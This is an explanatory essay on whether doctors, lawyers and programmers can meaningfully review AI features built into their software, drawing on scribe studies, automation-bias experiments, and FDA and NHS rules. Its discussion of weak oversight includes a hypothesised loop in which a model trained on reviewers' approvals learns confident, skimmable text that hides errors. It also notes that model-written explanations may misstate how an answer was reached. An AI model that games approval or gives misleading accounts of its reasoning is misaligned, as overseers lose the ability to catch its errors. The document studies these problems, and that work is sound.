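# Can End Users Meaningfully Oversee AI Features Embedded in Professional Software?

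## What embedded AI features are and what overseeing them means

An embedded AI feature is an AI function inside software that a professional already uses for other work. A doctor opens the patient record system to look at test results and finds a draft reply to a patient's message. A lawyer types a question into a legal research service that used to return a list of cases, and gets a written answer with the cases cited under it. A programmer asks the coding agent in an editor for a new function, and the agent writes it into the file. In all three examples, a language model has done work that the professional used to do, and the professional, here called the end user, has to check it before it takes effect.

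Organisations cite that check when they explain why the features are safe. An IT director at BJC HealthCare, which shares a record system with Washington University's medical school, told WashU, "There is no automation without clinician approval." Whether such approval stops errors or only records a click depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time they have and how often the model is wrong.

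Medicine offers the best-documented cases. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) describes note drafting as rapidly becoming one of the most widely adopted uses of generative AI in clinical care. Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records, launched its version for doctors in February 2026 and for nurses in March (Southwick, 2026, *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*). The feature records the visit, drafts the note and, according to Epic, queues up orders based on the conversation. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston health system, a related tool drafts plain-language explanations for patients while clinicians review lab results (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

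### From a conversation to a signed note

Four parties shape what such a feature produces. The model developer trains the language model. The vendor builds the feature into the software it sells, often using another company's model. The deploying organisation (a hospital, firm or agency) buys the software and sets the conditions of its use. The end user acts on the output or signs it.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes the routine for a follow-up visit at the heart clinic of OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that adopted Epic's feature early. The cardiologist asks whether the patient minds the computer listening in, taps a phone and starts talking. The phone serves only as a microphone and uploads the recording when the visit ends. A progress note appears on the desktop 15 to 60 seconds later for the cardiologist to read, correct and sign. The system deletes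 the audio after a week.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces the several conversions between the tap and the note. First, the device turns sound into numbers. The end user has the most control at this step, because the doctor decides whether to record, where to put the phone and what to say aloud. If the doctor sees a swollen ankle but does not mention it, the recording will not include it.

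Speech recognition software then turns the numbers into text, picking the most plausible words, and may label each stretch of speech with a speaker. The vendor controls this step. In Amsterdam, speech recognition once transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", an error that a reader will notice. Wrong speaker labels are harder to spot because the resulting sentences still make sense. Kuhn warns that they can turn a doctor's question into a patient's statement, or a relative's illness into the patient's own.

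A language model writes the note from the transcript, following instructions about format. In Epic's version, it also draws on the patient's chart. The developer's training shapes what the model tends to get wrong. The vendor, sometimes with the hospital's help, decides which model to use and how it receives the chart. At this stage, the model can record a symptom the patient denied as one the patient has, or a tentative diagnosis as a firm one. It can also leave out details. Omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors in a simulated test of five products that Kuhn summarises. Meijer and de Jong once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about a past cancer.

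Each step works only from what the previous step passed on. The clinician checks last and is the only reviewer in the chain who was in the room.

The deploying organisation decides who gets the feature, what training they receive and whether anyone audits the results. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also lists questions for buyers to settle, including whether the user can read the transcript, correct it, and return to it after the note is finished. Access to the transcript matters because without it a doctor can check the note only against memory.

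AI-drafted replies to patients show the same division of control in more detail. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied this feature at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. One OpenAI model sorted incoming messages into four categories fixed by Epic. Each category had its own prompt, a set of written instructions that the software combined with the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as allergies, medication and coming appointments. A second OpenAI model then wrote the draft. A team of medical and technical experts had written the prompts and tested each version on at least 20 old messages. The clinicians could not see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic kept the researchers from publishing them. Clinicians could only choose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply, and decide the final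 wording.

### How this differs from opening a chatbot

A doctor or lawyer who opens a general chatbot in a browser decides whether to ask, when to ask, and what to tell the model. An embedded feature can make all three choices for them.

The vendor or the employer may switch the feature on for everybody, so a draft appears whether or not the user wanted one. BJC and WashU extended drafted replies to all outpatient clinicians, while the Dutch hospital gave access only to clinicians who had accepted an invitation and finished an online course.

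The software also gathers the information the model works from. This helps when a patient mentions "a diuretic", because Epic's feature can match the word to the furosemide 20 mg on the medication list, which a standalone recorder cannot do. But it also makes the draft harder to review. Unlike someone who pasted the facts in, a reviewer who receives a finished draft does not know which parts of the chart went into it, or whether the medication list it relied on was out of date.

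Checking a draft also takes time from other work, since the draft arrives while the clinician is seeing patients or answering messages. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 153 seconds on a message, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank reply. They wrote faster but took longer to begin (53 seconds compared with 34), so reading the draft may have taken up most of the time saved in writing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found similar results across live pilots, with low uptake, nearly every draft needing edits and inconsistent time savings.

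Visit notes are longer. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) estimated that reading 248 drafted notes at an ordinary pace, without looking anything up, would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice documentation, cites simulations in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. At those rates, a clinician with 40 drafts a day would need half an hour to read them or three hours to edit them. A hospital that buys the feature to save time has an incentive to plan for the half hour.

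### Meaningful and nominal oversight

Meaningful oversight is review by someone who can detect wrong outputs, is free to reject them, and does so often enough that fewer errors get through. Review falls short of this if, for example, a junior employee spots a mistake but lacks the authority to overrule the software, or a senior employee has that authority but no time to read the draft.

Nominal oversight exists on paper or as a click but would let most errors through. A mandatory "approve" button can be part of either nominal or meaningful oversight. The Dutch hospital's software required users to open a draft before sending it, which guarantees that a person acts but not that they notice errors. Oversight can also fall between nominal and meaningful. A reviewer who stops four errors in ten does some good but still misses most of them.

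The best-known reason why review becomes more nominal is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who described how people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to commission errors, where people act on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

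Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both kinds of error in one experiment. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe from lists of drugs on simulated software, and every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios (omission errors) and dropped the safe one in 64% (commission errors), compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check in the built-in drug reference.

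These were students working with simple pop-up warnings, and practising doctors reading a drafted note may behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work too, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

When a model drafts text, "omission" can refer to an error by the model or by the person. The model omits something if it leaves an allergy out of a note. A doctor who sees nothing on the page to suggest a gap and signs the note makes an omission error in the sense used here.

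### The stages of a catch

Catching an error in an AI feature's output takes five steps, and a reviewer can fail at any of them. The reviewer has to decide to check, check the right thing, produce evidence of the error, recognise what the evidence means, and correct the fault.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 programmers through a very similar sequence. The participants worked on short Python tasks with a coding agent, in an editor the researchers had built. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that no failed test, warning or odd appearance reveals. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, yet passed the automatic checks. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the fault, and neither would a sensible test such as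 entering a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test run. In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's actual requirements; in most of the others, they reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Thirty-five attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants understood that evidence in 30 attempts and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in less targeted ways.

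The largest share of failures came at the second stage, where participants checked something but not the right thing. Few failed to check at all, so telling them to check more would have addressed few of the failures. Participants also usually didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 attempts that missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The exact proportions depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

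The same stages apply outside programming. A lawyer who confirms that a cited case exists may still not have checked whether it supports the sentence it follows. Cardiologists at the Amsterdam clinic were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. Meijer and de Jong found this habit unsafe with AI drafts, because the model's mistakes are unexpected and easy to overlook. The third stage is often the hardest for a drafted note, because the doctor cannot repeat the visit the way a programmer can rerun code. If the error is a missing detail, there is also no sentence to test.

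### Counting the errors that escape

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. An escaped error is one that passes the reviewer and takes effect. A simple formula connects them:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a doctor receives 40 drafts a day, first from a weaker model and later from a better one. Suppose also that as mistakes become rarer, the doctor grows less watchful, and the share of them the doctor catches halves. These figures are hypothetical.

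| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per day | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Flawed drafts per day | 2 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% |
| Errors caught per day | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Errors escaping per day | 1.2 | 0.32 |

The better model does less harm, even though review now catches only a tenth as many errors. If the doctor stopped reviewing altogether, 0.4 errors a day would get through, a third of the number that got through under the weaker model with review. The catch rate alone therefore can't show whether patients are safe or worse off than before.

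The better model also requires more reading for each error caught. At 45 seconds a draft, the doctor reads for half an hour a day with either model, but catching one error takes about 38 minutes of reading with the weaker model and more than six hours with the better one. Attention would probably suffer. Good drafts also encourage wider use, which can offset the lower error rate. At 150 drafts a day, with the same 1% error rate and 20% catch rate, as many errors would get past the doctor with the better model as did with the weaker one at 40.

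Measured catch rates and error rates both vary widely between tasks, partly because researchers count different things. In one simulation Kuhn cites, 70% of 44 drafted notes contained at least one error, far above the 5% assumed here. The formula also gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a wrong dose, and it leaves out the mistakes the doctor would have made writing the note alone. A hospital would need to know about those mistakes to decide whether the feature, with imperfect review, makes the record better or worse.

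## The case for making the professional user the check

One position is that the person who uses an AI feature should catch its errors. On this view, the doctor, lawyer or programmer is the main safeguard, and vendors and regulators have done their part if that person can review the output.

### The argument

Professionals have information about the case that the model lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks frightened, a lawyer knows what a client most wants to avoid, and a programmer knows which old system the new code has to work with. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and a clinical director at the AI scribe company Heidi, cites a University of Edinburgh-led review of 27 studies. It found that scribes capture what people say but can miss what they mean, partly because facial expressions and emotions may not reach the transcript unless somebody describes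 them aloud. A doctor who was in the room can add those details. This advantage shrinks when a feature summarises years of records that the doctor has never read.

Professionals also answer for plenty of work they did not produce. Senior doctors sign juniors' notes, and lawyers answer for filings that someone else drafted. The physician Sam Ashoo wrote in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that doctors have always been responsible for decisions that draw on tests, guidelines and decision support software, so it made sense in 2024 to hold them responsible for their use of AI too. None of this requires them to redo the work. A doctor who receives a surprising potassium result asks whether the number fits the patient, and orders another test if it doesn't. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a laboratory runs its own quality controls before it releases a result, and because a plausible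 but wrong sentence in an AI-written note doesn't surprise the doctor.

The user sees each output before it takes effect. A vendor can measure a feature's average performance, and a regulator can assess the version it receives, but neither reads the note the feature drafts for a particular patient. Fixing an error in that draft may take the doctor a few seconds, but once the doctor signs the note, other clinicians may act on the error. User review also needs no new rule each time a vendor changes its model. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose member boards license and discipline American doctors, argued in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that rules for specific AI applications would be ineffective because regulators could not keep up with the technology.

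Holding one named person responsible also avoids a dispute among the model developer, the vendor, the hospital and the doctor over whose fault an error was. NHS England describes liability for AI products as complex and largely uncharted, with little case law. When several parties share responsibility, each may assume another has checked the note. A doctor who could lose their licence has reason to read it carefully, and a patient harmed by a wrong note knows whom to complain to.

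This argument does not require perfect reviewers, because professionals also make mistakes without AI. *For the record* cites a finding from nursing that staff never recorded about half of the patient problems they discussed aloud.

### The US exclusion for decision support software

Congress wrote much of this reasoning into the definition of a medical device. Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance last updated on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exclusion, which requires software to meet four criteria.

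Software does not meet Criterion 1 if it analyses medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace. An AI feature that reads X-rays therefore remains a device even if a radiologist checks every result. FDA treats single readings differently from continuous ones. Software can meet the criterion if it uses one glucose result from a laboratory, but not if it uses the continuous readings from a glucose monitor.

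Under Criterion 2, the software may instead work with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, or with general medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines. FDA means the kind of information that clinicians would discuss with each other, or with a patient, when making a decision. A radiologist's written report qualifies, although the scan does not.

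Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Software fails if it advises patients or, in principle, if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options. FDA has loosened the second restriction in practice. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison with the 2022 version, the agency now more explicitly permits single recommendations through enforcement discretion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Reviewing a single recommendation demands more of doctors, because they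 can simply agree with it without having to compare options.

Criterion 4 makes the user the check by requiring that the vendor intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that vendors explain who the software is for, which data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and what clinical studies of it found. For each patient, the software should also display the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing test results.

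Software for urgent decisions fails FDA's Criterion 4 because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says urgency makes worse. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke can therefore avoid device regulation, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Sepsis alarms also remain regulated as devices.

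Two of the FDA's examples show how much disclosure it expects. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and reports missing data. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and its users have the time and training to review it. It fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record the software used, whether the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which factors led to the recommendation.

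These requirements make review possible, but they don't establish that doctors do it. FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum rate at which users must catch errors, so a tool could qualify even if most of its users accepted whatever it recommended. With a language model, as Ashoo points out, the model also generates the explanation for its recommendation, and that explanation may not accurately describe how it reached the answer. A doctor could find the explanation convincing without having reviewed the real basis for the recommendation.

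The American rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants software now outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside it.

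### Rules for doctors who use AI

Professional bodies regulate the clinicians who use these products, and they have put the duty to check on the clinician more plainly than device law, which covers the products themselves.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm that follows. Delegates from the country's 70 state medical boards adopted the policy in April 2024, according to FSMB's announcement (2024). The policy is not law, but the boards it advises can discipline doctors. They have no authority over software, so holding the doctor responsible lets them use their existing powers. FSMB wants the boards to apply more scrutiny as a tool's function comes closer to practising medicine.

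Doctors should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation, and should write down their reason for departing from one. FSMB expects them to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool arrived at its output, though it would not ban tools too complex for anyone to explain step by step. Doctors must also review any records they create with AI. Boards already treat inadequate record-keeping as misconduct, and it accounted for 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

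In the same policy, FSMB also asks hospitals that choose AI tools to educate doctors about them, share reports on how each tool performs, and regularly review whether it works. It asks for tools that boards can audit. The doctor is accountable, but the doctor's ability to check the AI depends partly on vendors and hospitals, which the boards do not regulate.

England has more specific rules for AI-drafted notes. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of a scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. NHS England released the guidance in April 2026 (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026) and last edited the advice for professionals in May. Clinicians must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct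 errors before the information enters the record. If the software has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation too. NHS England also suggests ending letters with a line saying that a scribe helped write them and that the health or care professional, identified by role, has reviewed the content and takes responsibility for it.

The advice does not set a minimum time for a meaningful review, which leaves that decision to clinicians and their employers. In separate guidance, NHS England lists automation bias among the risks that organisations need to reduce. It also warns that an NHS trust may be liable if no other party is, so a clinician's acceptance of responsibility does not settle who pays.

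British regulators have since left more of the checking to clinicians. NHS England had told organisations that a scribe would probably count as a medical device if it used generative AI to summarise consultations. In July 2026, the UK's medicines and devices regulator clarified that scribes intended only for transcribing, summarising and drafting documentation are not medical devices, Cooper reports in Healthcare Today. They must still meet the NHS's own safety standards for digital products.

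### Training the reader

Cooper concludes that the missing safeguard is training. He writes in Healthcare Today that about 40% of British GPs now use a scribe, and that the safety control is "a clinician reading carefully, and almost nobody has been trained to do it". In September 2026 a national commission recommended staged authorisation of medical AI and continuous monitoring once it is in use. Cooper welcomes these recommendations but argues that they also expand the clinician's job.

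Heidi has a commercial interest in this argument. If the main problem is untrained readers, much of the remedy falls to health services and their staff, whereas vendors bear more of the cost if the main problem is scribe errors that people can't easily spot, since the remedy is then a better product or stricter approval. The article appeared as a sponsored feature, in which Cooper declares the interest and says he is writing about the risk because suppliers alone cannot fix it.

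He may still be right. Clinicians who knew where scribes tend to fail could focus there, and a short course would cost far less than a second reviewer. But the proposal depends on training that helps clinicians catch more errors, and Ashoo cites a trial in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice.

### A precedent from dictation

The most encouraging figures for human review come from speech recognition. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it doesn't mention who reviewed them. The original study is less reassuring about doctors as reviewers.

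*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated at two American health care organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

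| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then roughly halved what remained. That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who might have caught many of the obvious mistakes if the transcriptionists had not fixed them first. But the study gives no reason to expect that a doctor working alone would get from 63.6% to 7.8%.

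Transcriptionists edited text as their job and had the recording, while doctors typically signed about a day after the text came back, and some evidently did not read it closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous mark so the doctor can fill it in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Less visible errors survived too. When one doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed, the software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

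Zhou and colleagues warned that shifting all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if clinicians could not review their notes adequately. Using an AI scribe without a human editor shifts the editing in this way. Speech recognition software in 2016 made about seven errors per hundred words, and some were absurd, as when it turned one doctor's "follow up in 3 to 5" days into a remark about neck veins. A language model's mistakes are harder to notice because it writes fluent sentences.

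The study does support a more modest version of the case. Signed notes contained 0.3 errors per hundred words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes the researchers had examined earlier. Software with good human review may therefore produce a more accurate record than a doctor typing alone, but the review in this study included a second person whose job was to find the errors.

### What has to be true

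Whether the professional user can serve as the main check depends on several factual claims, all of which researchers can test:

1. Users have evidence against which to check the output, such as their own memory of the visit, a transcript or the underlying sources.
2. They catch a large share of the serious errors during ordinary work, and keep doing so after hundreds of good drafts in a row.
3. Checking takes clearly less time than doing the task unaided, and employers allow that time. Ashoo doubts this for answers that combine several studies, because a doctor may have to read the studies and rebuild the argument to find out whether the conclusion follows.
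4. Accountability makes users check more effectively. If it only determines whom to blame afterwards, it doesn't protect the patient.
5. No other use of the same money and effort, such as a dedicated editor or more testing by the vendor, would stop more errors.

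## The case that user oversight is mostly nominal

Critics of user oversight accept that a doctor has information about the patient that a model lacks, but they doubt that it helps doctors catch many errors. They also think the promise of a human check makes everyone else less careful.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest version of this case. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these documents require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed tools look acceptable. He treats this false reassurance as a result of the failed oversight, but it needs separate evidence, because people could review badly without making anyone less cautious about the tools.

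Most of Green's examples are tools that score or identify people, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't check such a prediction against memory the way a doctor can check an AI-drafted note, so Green's findings may not fully apply to embedded features.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, mostly following the European Union's data protection law. Read literally, these rules stop applying once any person takes part, so an agency could escape them by having somebody click a button. Fourteen documents stress that officials remain free to depart from the software's recommendation. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the tool, understand how it works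 and weigh other evidence.

Green compares these demands with research on how people behave. Freedom to overrule a tool's outputs helps only if people overrule the wrong ones. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode their software, but frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explanations didn't reliably help, and in some studies they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after researchers trained people and told them to verify the output.

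Not all the evidence supports this case. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He writes that "the vast majority" of research finds people unable to provide reliable oversight, so they may still be able to do so in some workplaces.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a more recent study, had 63 people try an AI system for reviewing research literature, and 22 of them said they would accept its written summaries and reports without additional checking. They had used the system only briefly, and it had compulsory checkpoints. These self-reports are weaker evidence than errors users actually miss, but a vendor can't assume that users will check output just because the interface lets them.

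Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more of the blame on working conditions. They argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Vendors and policymakers tell users to "review" and "double-check", but "the mechanisms users would need to do this effectively are virtually absent". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. Someone supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's requests, keep track of its plan and judge whether each step is safe, while the record of its actions grows faster than they can read it. After enough requests, people approve without paying close attention. Programmers similarly told Dissanayake and colleagues that they stayed active without necessarily thinking about the content.

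### Whether reviewing wears away the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When machines take over routine work, operators lose practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually fail to notice that an important clause is missing.

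The slogan overstates the evidence for this. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into lost skills, complaints from developers who supervise coding agents, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during essay writing is at most indirect evidence that a doctor would miss a drug allergy. The risk also varies between professions. The contract lawyer stops doing the work he has to judge, whereas a doctor with an AI scribe still questions and examines the patient and loses practice mainly in writing up the visit.

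One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. That answer is weaker for many embedded features. For example, a user can evaluate a drafted letter as they would a search result, because nothing happens until somebody sends it.

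Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential problem in which poor review could make the AI itself worse. Suppose a vendor counts every approval as a sign of quality and trains its model on those approvals. Tired reviewers approve text that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so the model would learn to produce more of it, and reviewers would then find errors even harder to notice. Whether this happens depends on how vendors use their users' approvals.

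### What the person is there for

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful for something else. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes lawmakers for rarely saying what they want the person to do. It lists nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, taking over when the software fails, giving reasons to those affected, protecting their dignity, slowing decisions down, and taking the blame. Some rules may simply preserve jobs.

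Assigning responsibility and correcting errors require different things from the user. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it gives the patient someone to hold responsible but doesn't correct any errors. To correct them, the doctor needs time and something to check the note against. If a rule requires a clinician to approve the note without specifying what the approval is for, nobody can tell whether the rule is working.

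Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for policymakers' mistaken assumption that a person and a machine together will simply combine the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Pairing people with machines also creates new problems, such as badly timed handovers. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver no time to act.

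Companies can also gain from keeping a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues point out that the American exclusion for decision support software lets makers of software for doctors avoid costly regulation by designing their products this way.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains how a person can take the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

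One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed her glancing down just before the impact, and news coverage soon focused on her. The local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report found that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Volvo's automatic braking was disabled whenever the software was driving. That braking would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may still have deserved some blame, but she had no say in the decision to disable it.

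Elish is writing about public blame, and courts may divide liability differently. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technician could learn of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. A doctor who signs a drafted note has a weaker claim to ignorance, because the error was on the screen.

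Experiments give the idea some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Research on driving is less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

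### How review gives cover to flawed tools

Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. There is no reason to use the scores unless they sometimes change sentences, and when they do, the court's worries remain. He also cites evidence that judges use their discretion in harsh and racially biased ways.

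Human review also lets an agency praise a tool while excusing its flaws. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work. The detectives could have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them that system.

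Green proposes requiring institutions to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first publish a report explaining why the tool is suitable for the decision, how much human judgement the decision needs, and how accurate and fair the tool proved in tests. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to show in experiments that they could do the job and that decisions improved with the tool. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because such studies are quick, and then the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve it, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

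This reverses the burden of proof, since the agency would have to assume that review doesn't work until it had evidence that it does. A hospital that followed the same rule would measure how many scribe errors its doctors catch before relying on their review. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who researches human oversight at Oxford, said that an organisation can give a reviewer two sheets of instructions and tick a box, but would have to test the reviewer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work. He conceded that such testing is slow and expensive. Green designed his scheme for courts, police forces and welfare agencies, and a four-person law firm could hardly run an experiment each time its research software changed models.

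### Whether weak review is worse than none

Even if the critics are right that reviewers miss most errors, a reviewer who catches one error in five still leaves fewer errors than having no reviewer, as long as everything else stays the same.

Human review might catch many false accusations even when its results look poor, as in a case that Crootof and colleagues use as a warning. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. An error rate of 44% is still terrible. But suppose the two groups of cases were alike and reviewers never cleared a real fraud. Of every 100 accusations, 93 would be false and 7 true before review, and reviewers would have to reject about 87 of the 93 false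 ones to bring the error rate down to 44%. The groups may well have differed, so the real catch rate could be much lower, but these figures don't justify removing the reviewers.

Review can do net harm because reviewers may replace correct outputs with wrong ones, and a catch rate does not measure these mistakes. The risk is serious where the software predicts better than the person does, but probably smaller when a doctor reviews an AI-drafted visit note, because the doctor has better information than the model.

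Organisations may also use worse tools, use them more widely or drop other safeguards because they expect users to review the output. If reviewers catch a share *c* of errors, the earlier formula for escaped errors implies that their benefit disappears once these changes multiply the number of flawed outputs by 1 ÷ (1 − *c*).

| Catch rate | Increase in flawed outputs that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
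| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 400% |

False reassurance is most dangerous where review is weakest. Suppose doctors catch a fifth of an AI scribe's errors. If a hospital relies on that review to justify accepting a scribe that makes 25% more errors, as many errors will go uncaught as if it had used the more accurate scribe with no review.

There is good evidence that the promise of review affects which tools the law allows. The Wisconsin court accepted COMPAS on the understanding that judges would use their discretion. The American exclusion for decision support software also relies on doctors to use their own judgment, although vendors have to disclose more in return.

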